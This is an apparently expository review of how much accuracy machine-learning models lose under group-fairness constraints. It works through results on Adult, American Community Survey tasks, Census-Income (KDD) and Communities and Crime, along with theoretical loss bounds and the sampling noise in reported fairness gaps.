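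Equalizing only the average predictions can also preserve far more accuracy than equalizing the full distributions. In the artificial data from *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, a linear model without access to the protected attribute has to drop one of the two features to equalize its average predictions, which leaves it with an R squared of 0.83. To equalize the full distributions, it would also have to drop the other feature, which differs only in spread, and its R squared would be 0.

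For Communities and Crime, the same paper's comparison with adversarial training comes closest to a direct test. Adversarial training pushes predictions towards full independence from the ten attributes, and at most levels of DPVar it was not among the methods with the lowest error. This is consistent with the idea that full independence reduces accuracy more, but adversarial training is also sensitive to its settings, so the independence requirement may not be the reason.

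Results from different papers suggest that models lose modestly less accuracy when they equalize only group averages rather than whole distributions. FAUST lost about 0.26 of R squared under full parity when it could use each community's group. By the square rule, it would lose about 0.14 if it removed only about 74% of the distance between the groups. For a reduction of that size, the tree-based models of Giuliani and colleagues lost 0.09 to 0.11, but they had to equalize only the averages of two racial groups. The two papers define the groups differently, which could account for the whole difference. Letting FAUST use a community's group reduced its loss by about 0.11 of R squared, so on this dataset, whether a model can use the group may matter more than whether it equalizes averages or distributions.

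## Do the findings on Adult hold on other census data?

Some of the findings on Adult hold on other census data. On income data from 2018, a model that gives white and Black people equal rates of positive predictions loses 2.5 points of accuracy, close to the losses on Adult. But the loss varies by state from under 1% to nearly 5%, and on Adult itself it grows when researchers lower the income cut-off. Other prediction tasks from the 2018 survey have almost no gap between the two groups' rates to remove.

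### Rebuilding Adult with the incomes included

Adult records only whether a person earned more than $50,000, so researchers can't use it to test another cut-off. For *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues found the original survey records, which include each person's income.

The survey has more than 400 variables, and Adult's documentation doesn't say which ones its columns came from. For each column, the researchers searched for candidate variables and translated the codes by hand. They kept a candidate only if every row of Adult exactly matched a survey row on that column and all the columns already identified. This worked for 13 of the 15 columns and very nearly for native country. The survey weight, fnlwgt, had no exact match.

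Applying Adult's selection rules to the survey gave 49,531 people, 689 more than Adult has. Adult probably has fewer because its creators also used fnlwgt to select people.

### What the $50,000 cut-off does

In 1994, the median income in the United States was $26,000, and the $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. This is why the positive label is so rare in those two groups.

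As a result, models look unusually accurate for Black people and women. Ding and colleagues report that a logistic regression was correct for 85% of all people, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. But predicting that no woman earns more than $50,000 would be correct for about 89% of women, so the model improved on that by less than four points. For men, the same figures imply an improvement of about 12 points.

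To see how the cut-off affects fairness methods, the researchers moved it from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained boosted trees at each level. They then applied three methods:

- Learning fair representations (LFR) re-encodes the features before training.
- Exponentiated gradient combines several models trained under a fairness constraint.
- Threshold adjustment gives each group its own cut-off on the model's score.

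The loss of accuracy under demographic parity or equal opportunity was much larger with a cut-off near $25,000 than near $50,000. One likely reason is that a constant prediction is right only about half the time when the cut-off is near the median, so a constrained model can lose more accuracy before it does no better than one. The gap between groups' base rates can also be larger near the median. If 60% of men and 30% of women were above the cut-off, even a perfect model would have to misclassify about 10% of people to achieve demographic parity, compared with 6.5% at $50,000.

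The conflict between fairness definitions also depended on the cut-off. When exponentiated gradient enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. The penalties that made equal opportunity worse on Adult may therefore have worsened it less with a lower cut-off.

The size of these effects is less certain for LFR, because the researchers chose its settings at the $50,000 cut-off and kept them for all the others. They ran the other two methods with default settings throughout.

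### Five tasks from the American Community Survey

*Retiring Adult* also introduced replacements for Adult, drawn from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and people are legally required to answer it. The folktables software package builds five prediction tasks from the survey, for each state and Puerto Rico and for each year from 2014 to 2018.

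The table shows accuracy on the national data for 2018:

| Task | What the model predicts | Rows | Constant prediction | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | public health insurance, for people with low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | same address as a year ago, for young adults | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
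| ACSEmployment | having a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | a commute of more than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

ACSIncome is the closest to Adult. It selects people by almost the same rules and keeps the $50,000 cut-off, but incomes above that were much more common in 2018, so about 37% of people have the positive label instead of 24%. On ACSMobility, logistic regression is barely more accurate than always predicting the same label, so a fairness constraint could hardly lower its accuracy.

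### Differences between states and years

Ding and colleagues applied the same three methods to ACSIncome, this time to achieve demographic parity between white and Black people. They compared training one national model with training a separate model for each state:

| Method | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
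| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Threshold adjustment | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Threshold adjustment removed almost the whole gap and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. LFR lowered accuracy more and left most of the gap. This is weak evidence against LFR itself, because the researchers took its settings from a tutorial written for Adult, but it shows that settings chosen for Adult can fail on a very similar task.

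The results varied widely between states. Threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. LFR reduced the gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. A model that satisfied demographic parity in the state where it was trained could violate it in another.

The year of the data mattered less. When models trained on 2014 data were tested on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly but the gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method. However, four years is a short period, and the survey hardly changed during it.

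The paper conjectures that no method will beat threshold adjustment on these datasets if the adjustment starts from the best available unconstrained model. Its argument is that well-tuned trees are already close to the lowest possible error, and that threshold adjustment is optimal for a model that reaches it. However, threshold adjustment requires each person's group at prediction time, which many of the methods tested on Adult don't need.

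### Census-Income (KDD) and its rare positive label

Census-Income (KDD) asks nearly the same question as Adult, but only about 6% of its labels are positive. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, trained unconstrained neural networks on it ten times for each protected attribute:

| Protected attribute | Accuracy | AUC | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
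| Sex | 94.9% ± 0.5 | 0.940 | 3.6 ± 1.6 points |
| Race | 94.5% ± 0.8 | 0.944 | 1.4 ± 1.2 points |

Always predicting the more common label gives 93.7% accuracy on these rows. The networks' accuracy was only about one point higher, and it varied by almost that much between runs. They therefore need not lose more than about a point of accuracy to meet a fairness constraint. AUC is more informative here because it was well above chance and hardly varied between runs.

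Han and colleagues advise against using this dataset to study fairness because the gaps are so small. But they seem to have coded low income as the positive label, since they report almost 15 positive cases for every negative one and their other scores fit this reading. The coding doesn't affect the gap in positive predictions, but it changes two other measures considerably.

The first is equal opportunity. The reported gap of 0.8 points between men and women is for people with low incomes. The benchmark's equalized odds figure of 15.0 points implies a gap of 14 or 15 points among people with high incomes. The corresponding gap on Adult was 7.9 points.

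The other measure is the ratio used in the 80% rule. The benchmark reports 96%, which easily passes. Together with the 3.6-point gap, this implies that the networks predicted a high income for about 5% of men and 1% of women. If high income were the positive label, the ratio would be roughly 20% to 25%. So the dataset looks fair or very unfair depending on which label counts as positive.

The benchmark reports its constrained models only in plots that pool many datasets, so it gives no accuracy loss for Census-Income (KDD) alone.

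### Balanced accuracy

Some researchers use balanced accuracy on data like this, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A constant prediction always scores 50% on this measure. Suppose one model flags 40% of the people with high incomes and 1% of the others, while a second flags 85% and 15%. With 6.3% of labels positive, the first model has higher accuracy than the second (95% versus 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (69.5% versus 85%).

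*Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022) uses this measure to test AdaFair, a boosting method. In each round, AdaFair gives extra weight to misclassified people from the group the model currently treats worse. It then uses the number of rounds with the best combination of error and fairness on validation data.

Under demographic parity on Census-Income (KDD), AdaFair's balanced accuracy was 8.5 points higher than that of AdaBoost, the standard boosting method it builds on. This doesn't show that fairness improved the predictions, because AdaFair can also take balanced error into account. AdaBoost minimizes ordinary error, which can be low even when a model misses most of the few people with high incomes.

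SMOTEBoost is a better comparison because it corrects for the rare label but not for unfairness. AdaFair scored 3.5 points below it on Adult and 2 points below it on the larger Census-Income (KDD) dataset, so by this measure parity lowered performance on both.

On Census-Income (KDD), AdaFair beat SMOTEBoost by 7 points under equal opportunity. The original paper, *AdaFair* (2019), reported an 8-point lead over SMOTEBoost under equalized odds. A fairness constraint alone should not raise performance, so SMOTEBoost probably handled this dataset poorly. The 2-point loss under demographic parity may therefore be an underestimate.

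### Child poverty in census tracts

In an earlier experiment, Grari and colleagues used census data about areas instead of people. They predicted child poverty in census tracts, with the share of women as the protected attribute, and tested two definitions of fairness, demographic parity and equalized residuals. Equalized residuals requires the prediction errors to be independent of the share of women.

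| Requirement | Mean squared error | HGR before | HGR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.274 | – | – |
| Demographic parity | 0.526 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Equalized residuals | 0.334 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The HGR penalty nearly doubled the error under demographic parity but raised it by only 22% under equalized residuals. On Adult, too, equal opportunity and equalized odds, which also use the true labels, often reduce accuracy less than demographic parity does.

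The loss under demographic parity is surprisingly large, given that the dependence was already weak. An HGR of 0.21 means the share of women could explain at most 4.5% of the variance in the predictions. If the target has a variance of 1, as the errors suggest, subtracting the average prediction at each share of women would add only about 0.03 to the squared error, while the penalty added 0.25.

Full independence requires more than equal averages, but part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers set the penalty weights. They chose weights that gave all the methods they compared similar errors, between 0.526 and 0.541. A lighter penalty might have removed much of the dependence with a smaller increase in error. Giuliani and Lombardi's large loss on similar data is easier to explain, because they treated income as the protected attribute.

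### Fair tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once on a very large number of tables that can then make predictions on tables it has never seen. The user gives it some rows with labels and some without, and it predicts the missing labels without further training. These models now often match or beat carefully tuned boosted trees.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built fairness into this initial training. Their model, FairTFM, learned from 300,000 artificial tables. For each table, the training procedure picked a random column as the protected attribute and minimized

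loss = label prediction loss + λ × protected attribute prediction loss

A separate part of the network is trained to predict the protected attribute from the network's internal representation of each row. The procedure reverses the training signal from this part before it reaches the rest of the network, which therefore learns to remove information about the attribute from the representation. A larger λ removes more of it. A bank using this method could mark sex as the protected column. It would need to supply the sex of the people in the labeled rows, but not of the people it wants predictions for.

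The researchers set λ before training, so each value requires a separate model. Like the penalty weights described earlier, λ doesn't correspond to any particular level of fairness.

The tests of these models used two collections of tasks. The first has 120 tasks, one for each combination of the five American Community Survey tasks, eight states and three protected attributes (sex, race and age). The second has 12 tasks from six other datasets, and three of the 12 use Adult. XGBoost and TabPFNv2.5, a leading foundation model, have no fairness constraint. The gap is the average difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points.

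| Model | 120 tasks: accuracy | AUC | Gap | 12 tasks: accuracy | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.801 | 12.1 | 79.3% | 0.828 | 9.7 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.760 | 11.6 | 78.0% | 0.803 | 10.0 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 7.7 | 75.2% | 0.803 | 4.9 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 0.743 | 6.3 | 73.4% | 0.780 | 2.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 5.9 | 70.8% | 0.737 | 1.1 |

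FairTFM was 4 to 8 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5 on the first collection and 4 to 8.5 points less accurate on the second. Part of this difference is due to FairTFM's much smaller size rather than its fairness components. In a comparison on ten tasks, the version with a fairness weight of λ = 0.7 was about as accurate as a model of the same design without the fairness components, and its gaps were smaller. Raising λ from 0.7 to 25 lowered accuracy by about another 4 points on each collection.

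Always predicting the more common label is right 64% of the time on average across the five tasks in the national survey data. If the eight states are similar, FairTFM at its strictest setting (λ = 25) lost about 63% of TabPFNv2.5's accuracy gain over that baseline and removed 51% of the gap in positive predictions. Replacing half of TabPFNv2.5's predictions with the more common label would have removed about as much of the gap and lost less accuracy. FairTFM did better on equal opportunity, where it removed about 75% of the gap.

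On the 12 other tasks, always predicting the more common class would be right at least 71% of the time, based on the class ratios that Le Quy and colleagues and Han and colleagues list. The strictest version was 70.8% accurate, which is probably no better than always predicting the more common class, although its AUC shows that it could still rank people.

Kenfack and colleagues also compared FairTFM with XGBoost trained with exponentiated gradient. On the 12 tasks, exponentiated gradient cut XGBoost's gap from 10.0 to 6.2 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but it also lowered AUC from 0.803 to 0.695. As on Adult, how large the loss looks depends on the score used.

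The comparison may underrate exponentiated gradient, because its tolerance setting had almost no effect. With a tolerance of 0.90, which should allow nearly any gap, the average gap was still 6.6 points, so the method may not have been working as intended. A stricter version could have reached a smaller gap.

### Which findings from Adult recur?

The benchmark that covers Census-Income (KDD) also allows a direct comparison between Adult and the newer tasks, because Han and colleagues trained the same type of unconstrained network on all of them. The accuracy and AUC below come from the runs with sex as the protected attribute.

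| Dataset | Constant prediction | Accuracy | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.2% | 85.4% | 0.911 | 16.7 points | 12.2 points |
| ACSIncome | 58.8% | 82.3% | 0.903 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| ACSTravelTime | 51.5% | 66.4% | 0.735 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 63.3% | 71.9% | 0.753 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| ACSEmployment | 54.3% | 81.6% | 0.890 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| ACSMobility | 76.5% | 76.8% | 0.729 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

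The gap between men and women is large on Adult, about half that size on ACSIncome, and almost absent from three of the other tasks. On ACSMobility, the gap is small partly because the network predicts nearly the same label for everyone. Averages over all five tasks, such as those for FairTFM, therefore include many cases with little unfairness to remove.

The racial gap in true positive rates was no smaller in the 2018 data than in the 1994 data. In *Retiring Adult*, boosted trees correctly identified 58.0% of white people and 46.5% of Black people with high incomes in the rebuilt 1994 Adult data, a gap of 11.5 points. The gap was 14.8 points on the 2018 ACSIncome data, which has about 32 times as many rows.

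Adversarial training was erratic on other datasets as well as on Adult. Across the datasets in Han and colleagues' benchmark, it showed no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and changing its penalty weight did not reliably make the models fairer. The HSIC penalty had the best trade-off overall. On Adult, the HSIC penalty also lost the least accuracy of the four established penalties that Liu and colleagues tested.

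## Why does the loss differ so much from one task to another?

Constrained models lose almost nothing on some of these tasks and most of what they had learned on others. Part of each loss follows from the data and the definition of fairness, so no training method could avoid it. This part is large when the protected attribute and the target are closely related, as income and child poverty are. The rest comes from training that went wrong, overfitting, or a constraint that is stricter than necessary.

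### A perfect classifier on Adult

As noted earlier, a classifier that predicts every label in Adult correctly would have to give up about 6.5 points of accuracy to reach demographic parity. To see where this number comes from, suppose both groups must have the same rate of positive predictions, r. Moving a group's rate by ten points makes at least 10% of that group's predictions wrong, so the share of wrong predictions is at least

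men's share × |30.4% − r| + women's share × |r − 10.9%|

Women make up 16,192 of the 48,842 rows, or 33.2%. The result depends on where the common rate is set:

| Common rate | Who gets wrong predictions | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9%, the women's base rate | men | 13.0 points |
| 23.9%, the overall base rate | both | 8.6 points |
| 30.4%, the men's base rate | women | 6.5 points |

The last option is the cheapest because women are the smaller group. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, prove the general rule. A perfect classifier loses at least

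smaller group's share × reduction in the gap

If the total number of positive predictions has to stay the same, as when a bank can make only a fixed number of loans, the loss is the reduction multiplied by twice the product of the two groups' shares. On Adult, this gives the 8.6 points in the middle row.

The same rule gives very different losses on other tasks. The last column divides the loss by what a perfect classifier gains over always predicting "no".

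| Task | Gap in base rates | Smaller group's share | Least loss | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 19.5 points | 33% | 6.5 points | 27% |
| Adult, white or non-white | 10.1 points | 15% | 1.5 points | 6% |
| Census-Income (KDD), by sex | 7.5 points | nearly half | about 3.6 points | about 60% |
| Communities and Crime, 122 high-crime communities | 10.3 points | 48% | 5.0 points | 81% |

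Enforcing parity by race on Adult reduces accuracy only slightly, partly because few rows describe non-white people, so even many errors among them barely change overall accuracy. On the last two tasks, the positive label is so rare that losing a few points of accuracy removes most of a model's advantage over always predicting the negative label.

A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds without losing accuracy, because it makes no errors in either group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that the same is true of accuracy parity. Real models lose accuracy under these definitions only because they make errors at different rates in different groups.

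### A lower bound on the errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a bound that holds for every classifier, perfect or not. A group's rate of positive predictions can differ from its base rate by at most its error rate. So if two groups have the same rate of positive predictions, their base rates can't be further apart than the sum of their error rates. When parity is only approximate, the bound becomes

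men's error rate + women's error rate ≥ gap in base rates − gap in positive predictions

On the complete rows of Adult, the base rates are 31.0% and 11.3%. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one group must have an error rate of 9.85% or more. The adjusted perfect classifier's error rates add up to exactly 19.7%, with all of the errors in one group.

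However, Zhao and Gordon's theorem sets a minimum for the errors, not for the accuracy lost in reaching parity. Their unconstrained network's two error rates already added up to 27.5%, far above that minimum, so the theorem doesn't imply that the network had to lose any accuracy to reach parity. For the same reason, their experiments are consistent with the theory, as they say, but don't test it.

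### Why an imperfect classifier can lose less

Changing a perfect classifier's prediction always adds one error. Changing an ordinary classifier's prediction adds less on average, because some of the changed predictions were already wrong. For example, if women with a certain combination of features have a 45% chance of a high income, predicting "no" for them is wrong 45% of the time and predicting "yes" is wrong 55% of the time. Changing the prediction from "no" to "yes" therefore adds only 0.1 errors per woman on average.

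Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that the loss of the best possible constrained classifier is made up of such costs. Let η be the true probability of a positive label given a person's features. For accuracy, and leaving aside classifiers that make some decisions at random, their result becomes

loss = average over everyone of |2η − 1| × (1 if the decision changes, otherwise 0)

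They stress that this trade-off belongs to the problem and not to the technique used to solve it.

Each changed decision lowers accuracy more as the constraint gets stricter. Suppose that the first five-point increase in women's rate of positive predictions comes from women with an η between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next five points from women between 0.3 and 0.4. The first step lowers accuracy among women by 0.5 points and the second by 1.5. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that the best possible trade-off curve always has this shape for the common definitions of group fairness, so removing the last few points of a gap lowers accuracy the most.

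The loss in accuracy depends on what Menon and Williamson call alignment. If the features that make a high income likely also make it likely that the person is a man, then many of the decisions that have to change are far from the cut-off. If they don't, the most accurate classifier may already satisfy the constraint. In their simplest example, each case is a number x between −1 and 1, the label is positive when x is above 0, and the protected group consists of the cases above t. At t = 0, the label and the group are identical. As t rises, they differ in more cases, and a stricter constraint can be met without losing accuracy. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) also finds that the loss depends on this alignment and can be zero.

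Kamiran and Calders calculate what happens if someone picks the predictions to change at random within each group, without looking at η:

expected loss = (2 × accuracy − 1) × smaller group's share × reduction in the gap

The formula treats right and wrong predictions as equally likely to be changed. This underestimates the loss of accuracy for women in Adult, because a prediction that a woman earns $50,000 or less is right about nine times in ten.

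In the table, we apply both formulas to published results on Adult with sex as the protected attribute. In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, Žliobaitė (2015) relabeled some training rows near the cut-off, changing low-ranked men to negative and high-ranked women to positive. Kamiran and Calders duplicated or removed rows near the cut-off. Zhao and Gordon used adversarial training. All figures are in percentage points, and we calculated the two middle columns.

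| Model | Fall in the gap | Loss, perfect classifier | Loss, random changes | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Kamiran and Calders | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Decision tree, Žliobaitė | 11.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Logistic regression, Žliobaitė | 10.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Network, Zhao and Gordon, penalty weight 5 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Network, Zhao and Gordon, penalty weight 50 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

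The first three models lost a little over half as much accuracy as they would have with random changes, and the network with a penalty weight of 5 lost about a quarter as much. This is why the measured losses on Adult are mostly well below 6.5 points.

In the last row, by contrast, raising the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points, from 3.2 to 2.8, but lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points. Someone who knew each person's sex could have narrowed the gap by the same amount by changing the predictions for 0.4% of the women. That would have added at most 0.13 points of error, so nearly all of the extra loss was avoidable.

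A measured fall in the gap can also overstate the improvement, because fewer positive predictions leave less room for a gap. When Žliobaitė removed the sex column from a naive Bayes classifier's inputs, the gap fell from 13.5 to 10.9 points, but the overall rate of positive predictions also fell, from 15.4% to 14.4%. As a share of the largest gap possible at each rate, the gap fell from 60% to 51%, a proportionally smaller improvement.

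### A ceiling for numerical targets

For numerical targets, *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves a bound similar to Zhao and Gordon's, based on the difference between the groups' average target values. Suppose two groups of towns average 10 and 4 violent crimes per 1,000 residents, and a model's average prediction is the same for both. The model's average errors in the two groups then add up to at least 6, so at least one group has an average error of 3 or more.

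When the protected attribute is itself a number, we can derive a ceiling on R squared. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) notes a useful fact about squared error. The error that a constraint adds equals the average squared distance between the constrained predictions and the best unconstrained ones. The ceiling follows in three steps:

1. Let R0² be the R squared of the best unconstrained predictor. From the fact above, the constrained predictor's R squared is at most R0² times the square of its correlation with the best unconstrained predictor.
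2. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so a correlation of 1 is an angle of 0° and a correlation of 0 is a right angle. If the best predictor has a correlation of ρ with the protected attribute, the angle between them is arccos ρ. If the constrained predictor's correlation may not exceed τ, its angle to the attribute must be at least arccos τ.
3. The constrained predictor must therefore be at least arccos τ − arccos ρ away from the best one.

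When ρ is above τ, this gives

R² ≤ R0² × cos²(arccos τ − arccos ρ)

When ρ is at or below τ, a limit on the correlation requires no loss at all.

We calculated this ceiling ourselves; it is not a published result. A closely related paper, *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao and Dan, 2020), characterizes exactly which combinations of accuracy and independence are achievable in regression.

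The ceiling also applies when the limit is on HGR. HGR is the highest correlation obtainable by transforming the two variables, including the option of leaving both unchanged, so an HGR of at most 0.4 means an ordinary correlation of at most 0.4. The true maximum may be below the ceiling, because an HGR limit also restricts curved relationships and differences in spread.

Take an R0² of 0.69, which is what the unconstrained network reached on the 2015 census table, and a limit of 0.4. If ρ is 0.95, the two angles are 66.4° and 18.2°. The difference is 48.2°, its squared cosine is 0.44, and the ceiling is 0.31. If ρ is 0.6, the difference is only 13.3° and the ceiling is 0.65. Here are the ceilings for other values:

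| Correlation of the best predictor with the attribute | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The same limit can therefore leave R squared unchanged on one task and cut it by more than half on another, even if the models start from the same R squared and the training is flawless.

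### Child poverty and income

Income and child poverty are an extreme case, because whether a child counts as poor depends on the household's income.

To calculate the ceiling, we need ρ. If the protected attribute is among the model's inputs, ρ is the correlation between the true target and the attribute, divided by R0. The HGR between child poverty and income is about 0.8. HGR allows transformations of both variables, so the ordinary correlation may be smaller, but the ceiling applies to any transformation of income. If some transformation of income alone has a correlation of 0.8 with child poverty, ρ is 0.8/0.83, or 0.96, and the ceiling at a limit of 0.4 is 0.28. If the best such correlation is 0.75, ρ is 0.90 and the ceiling at the same limit is 0.39.

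The networks trained by Giuliani and Lombardi had an HGR of about 0.36 and an R squared of 0.19 to 0.22. The two ceilings on R squared at that HGR are 0.25 and 0.36, so at least two thirds of the loss, and perhaps as much as nine tenths, was unavoidable at that level of fairness.

Judging by the ceiling alone, a slightly looser limit would probably not have saved most of the accuracy. With a ρ of 0.95, the ceiling falls steadily, from 0.62 at a limit of 0.8 to 0.46 at 0.6 and 0.31 at 0.4, so a looser limit would have helped roughly in proportion.

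### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, measure the same division for classifiers. They call the part that comes from the data and the fairness definition aleatoric discrimination, and the part that comes from how people build the model epistemic discrimination. To separate the two, they estimate the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under a given limit on violations of equalized odds, then see how close existing methods come.

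The first estimate by Wang and colleagues does not account for what the features can reveal about the outcome, so it gives an accuracy limit of almost 100%. Their algorithm then repeatedly adds conditions to rule out combinations of true and false positive rates that no classifier could achieve with those features. On Adult, the Reduction and FairProjection methods came close to the resulting limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that new methods have little left to gain on such datasets.

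That conclusion needs two qualifications. They deliberately excluded overfitting by training on the whole dataset and drawing the test rows from it. Their limit is for equalized odds, so it is weak evidence about demographic parity. Still, since Reduction can come close to the best possible accuracy, its very poor result on Adult under default settings, described earlier, probably came from how it was set up and not from Adult.

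Optimization problems of this kind cause some avoidable loss. So does making a model fairer than the limit requires, which lowered the ceiling on the census table by about 0.03.

Overfitting matters most on Communities and Crime. The best unconstrained models reach an R squared of about 0.63 on held-out communities, and the HGR between the crime rate and the share of white residents is about 0.7. If a transformation of the share of white residents accounts for all of that dependence, ρ is 0.88, and the ceiling on R squared is 0.32 at the HGR limit of 0.3. Two of the three penalties gave a held-out HGR of roughly 0.37, where the ceiling is also 0.37. The constrained networks had an R squared of only 0.27 or 0.28, about 0.1 below that ceiling. The unconstrained network already trailed the best models by 0.11, so overfitting could account for the whole shortfall. If ρ is below 0.88, the ceiling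 is higher and more of the loss was avoidable.

A constraint can also be broader than its purpose requires. Someone who only wants equal average predictions, but limits HGR, may also remove useful differences in spread. In the artificial data with two features described earlier, R squared is 0.83 when only the averages must be equal and 0 under the HGR limit. On Adult, keeping the number of positive predictions fixed adds 2.2 points to the loss that parity alone causes for a perfect classifier. That requirement makes sense for a bank with limited funds but not for a model that only labels people.

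Even the unavoidable part of the loss can change if researchers collect better data. Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of the feature values for men in Adult and 10%, 50% or 70% of those for women, filling each blank with the column's most common value. The best achievable accuracy fell as they deleted more of the women's values. Equalized odds requires similar error rates in both groups, so poor information about women also limited how accurate a fair model could be for men.

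## Are the reported differences between methods larger than noise and tuning?

On Adult, requiring strict demographic parity by sex lowers accuracy by more than the measurement noise. Differences between two fairness methods are often a percentage point or less, and many of them could come from luck, extra tuning or a better starting model.

### How a curve can look better without a better method

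Suppose two papers plot trade-off curves for Adult, and accuracy is one percentage point higher on one curve at every fairness level. The difference may be due to chance. Researchers split the data at random, and a random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training rows. A different split or seed gives a slightly different score.

Unequal tuning can turn random variation between training runs into a consistent advantage. If a network's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, the best of 10 runs will be about 0.3 points above the average, and the best of 960 about 0.65 points above it. Someone who tries hundreds of settings for a new method and ten for its competitors will therefore tend to find the new method more accurate, even if the methods are equally good. Choosing settings on validation data and reporting results on test data removes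 the part of the lead that was luck, but not the part that comes from finding better settings.

The two papers may also have used different base models. In *CAFP*, XGBoost was 2.3 points more accurate on Adult than logistic regression without a fairness constraint. A method built on boosted trees could therefore have the higher curve even if its constraint lowered accuracy as much as the other method's did.

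### The sampling error of a parity gap

If groups a and b have n_a and n_b people in the test set, and the model gives positive predictions to shares p_a and p_b of them, the standard error of the gap is

√(p_a(1 − p_a)/n_a + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b)

Adult's test set has 16,281 rows, about 10,900 for men and 5,400 for women. If a model would give positive predictions to exactly 15% of each group in the whole population, the gap between the groups measured on this test set would have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so it would usually fall within 1.2 points of zero.

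Suppose a model flags communities as high-crime at a true rate of 30% in each racial group, and is tested on 400 held-out communities, half from each group. The standard error of the measured gap between the groups' flag rates is 4.6 points, so chance alone can easily produce a gap of 9 points in either direction. Narrowing that range to 1 point in either direction would take about 32,000 held-out communities, 16 times as many as the whole dataset has.

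Most papers report the size of the gap but not its direction, so chance makes a perfectly fair model look unfair. Its measured gap would average 0.5 points on Adult and 3.7 points on Communities and Crime.

Gaps in true positive rates are noisier because they depend only on people with positive labels. Adult's test set has about 590 women with high incomes. Even if a classifier's actual true positive rate is 60% for both sexes, the measured gap can be 4 points by chance. On Adult, FairGrad left an equal opportunity gap of about 2 points and two competing methods left about 4. One test set of this size is too small to establish that difference.

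Accuracy comparisons are more precise when both models are tested on the same rows, because much of the sampling error cancels. If two models disagree on 5% of Adult's test rows, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. A difference of less than about 0.35 points could therefore be due to chance, even ignoring the variation from retraining.

### A band around the best achievable curve

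Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, add this uncertainty to the trade-off plot. They aim to find the smallest fairness gap that any model of a given type can reach at each level of accuracy. They train one network that takes the penalty weight λ as an extra input, which requires at least ten times less computation than training a separate model for each λ. They vary λ at random during training so that the network approximates a model trained at whatever λ the user enters.

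They then measure the network's accuracy and fairness on rows they kept out of training. One way to get an interval for accuracy is Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − α, the true accuracy is within

δ = √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

of the accuracy measured on n rows. For a 95% interval, δ is 1.1 points with 16,281 rows and 6.8 points with 400. These intervals are wide because the inequality holds whatever the true accuracy is.

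Taufiq and colleagues combine the intervals for accuracy and fairness into a band that should contain the best achievable tradeoff curve. If a method's fairness gaps are above the band, a better model probably exists, but if they are inside it, sampling error could explain why the method looks weak.

They illustrate this with COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. One trained model gave different curves on two test splits, and one curve looked worse for accuracies between 62% and 66%, but both were inside the band. The curve of a poorly trained model was above the band. They also applied the method to Adult and other datasets, and report that it can reveal weaknesses in leading fairness methods. The lower edge of the band is harder to establish than the upper one because it depends on how close their own network comes to the best possible model.

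### How much do models vary between training runs?

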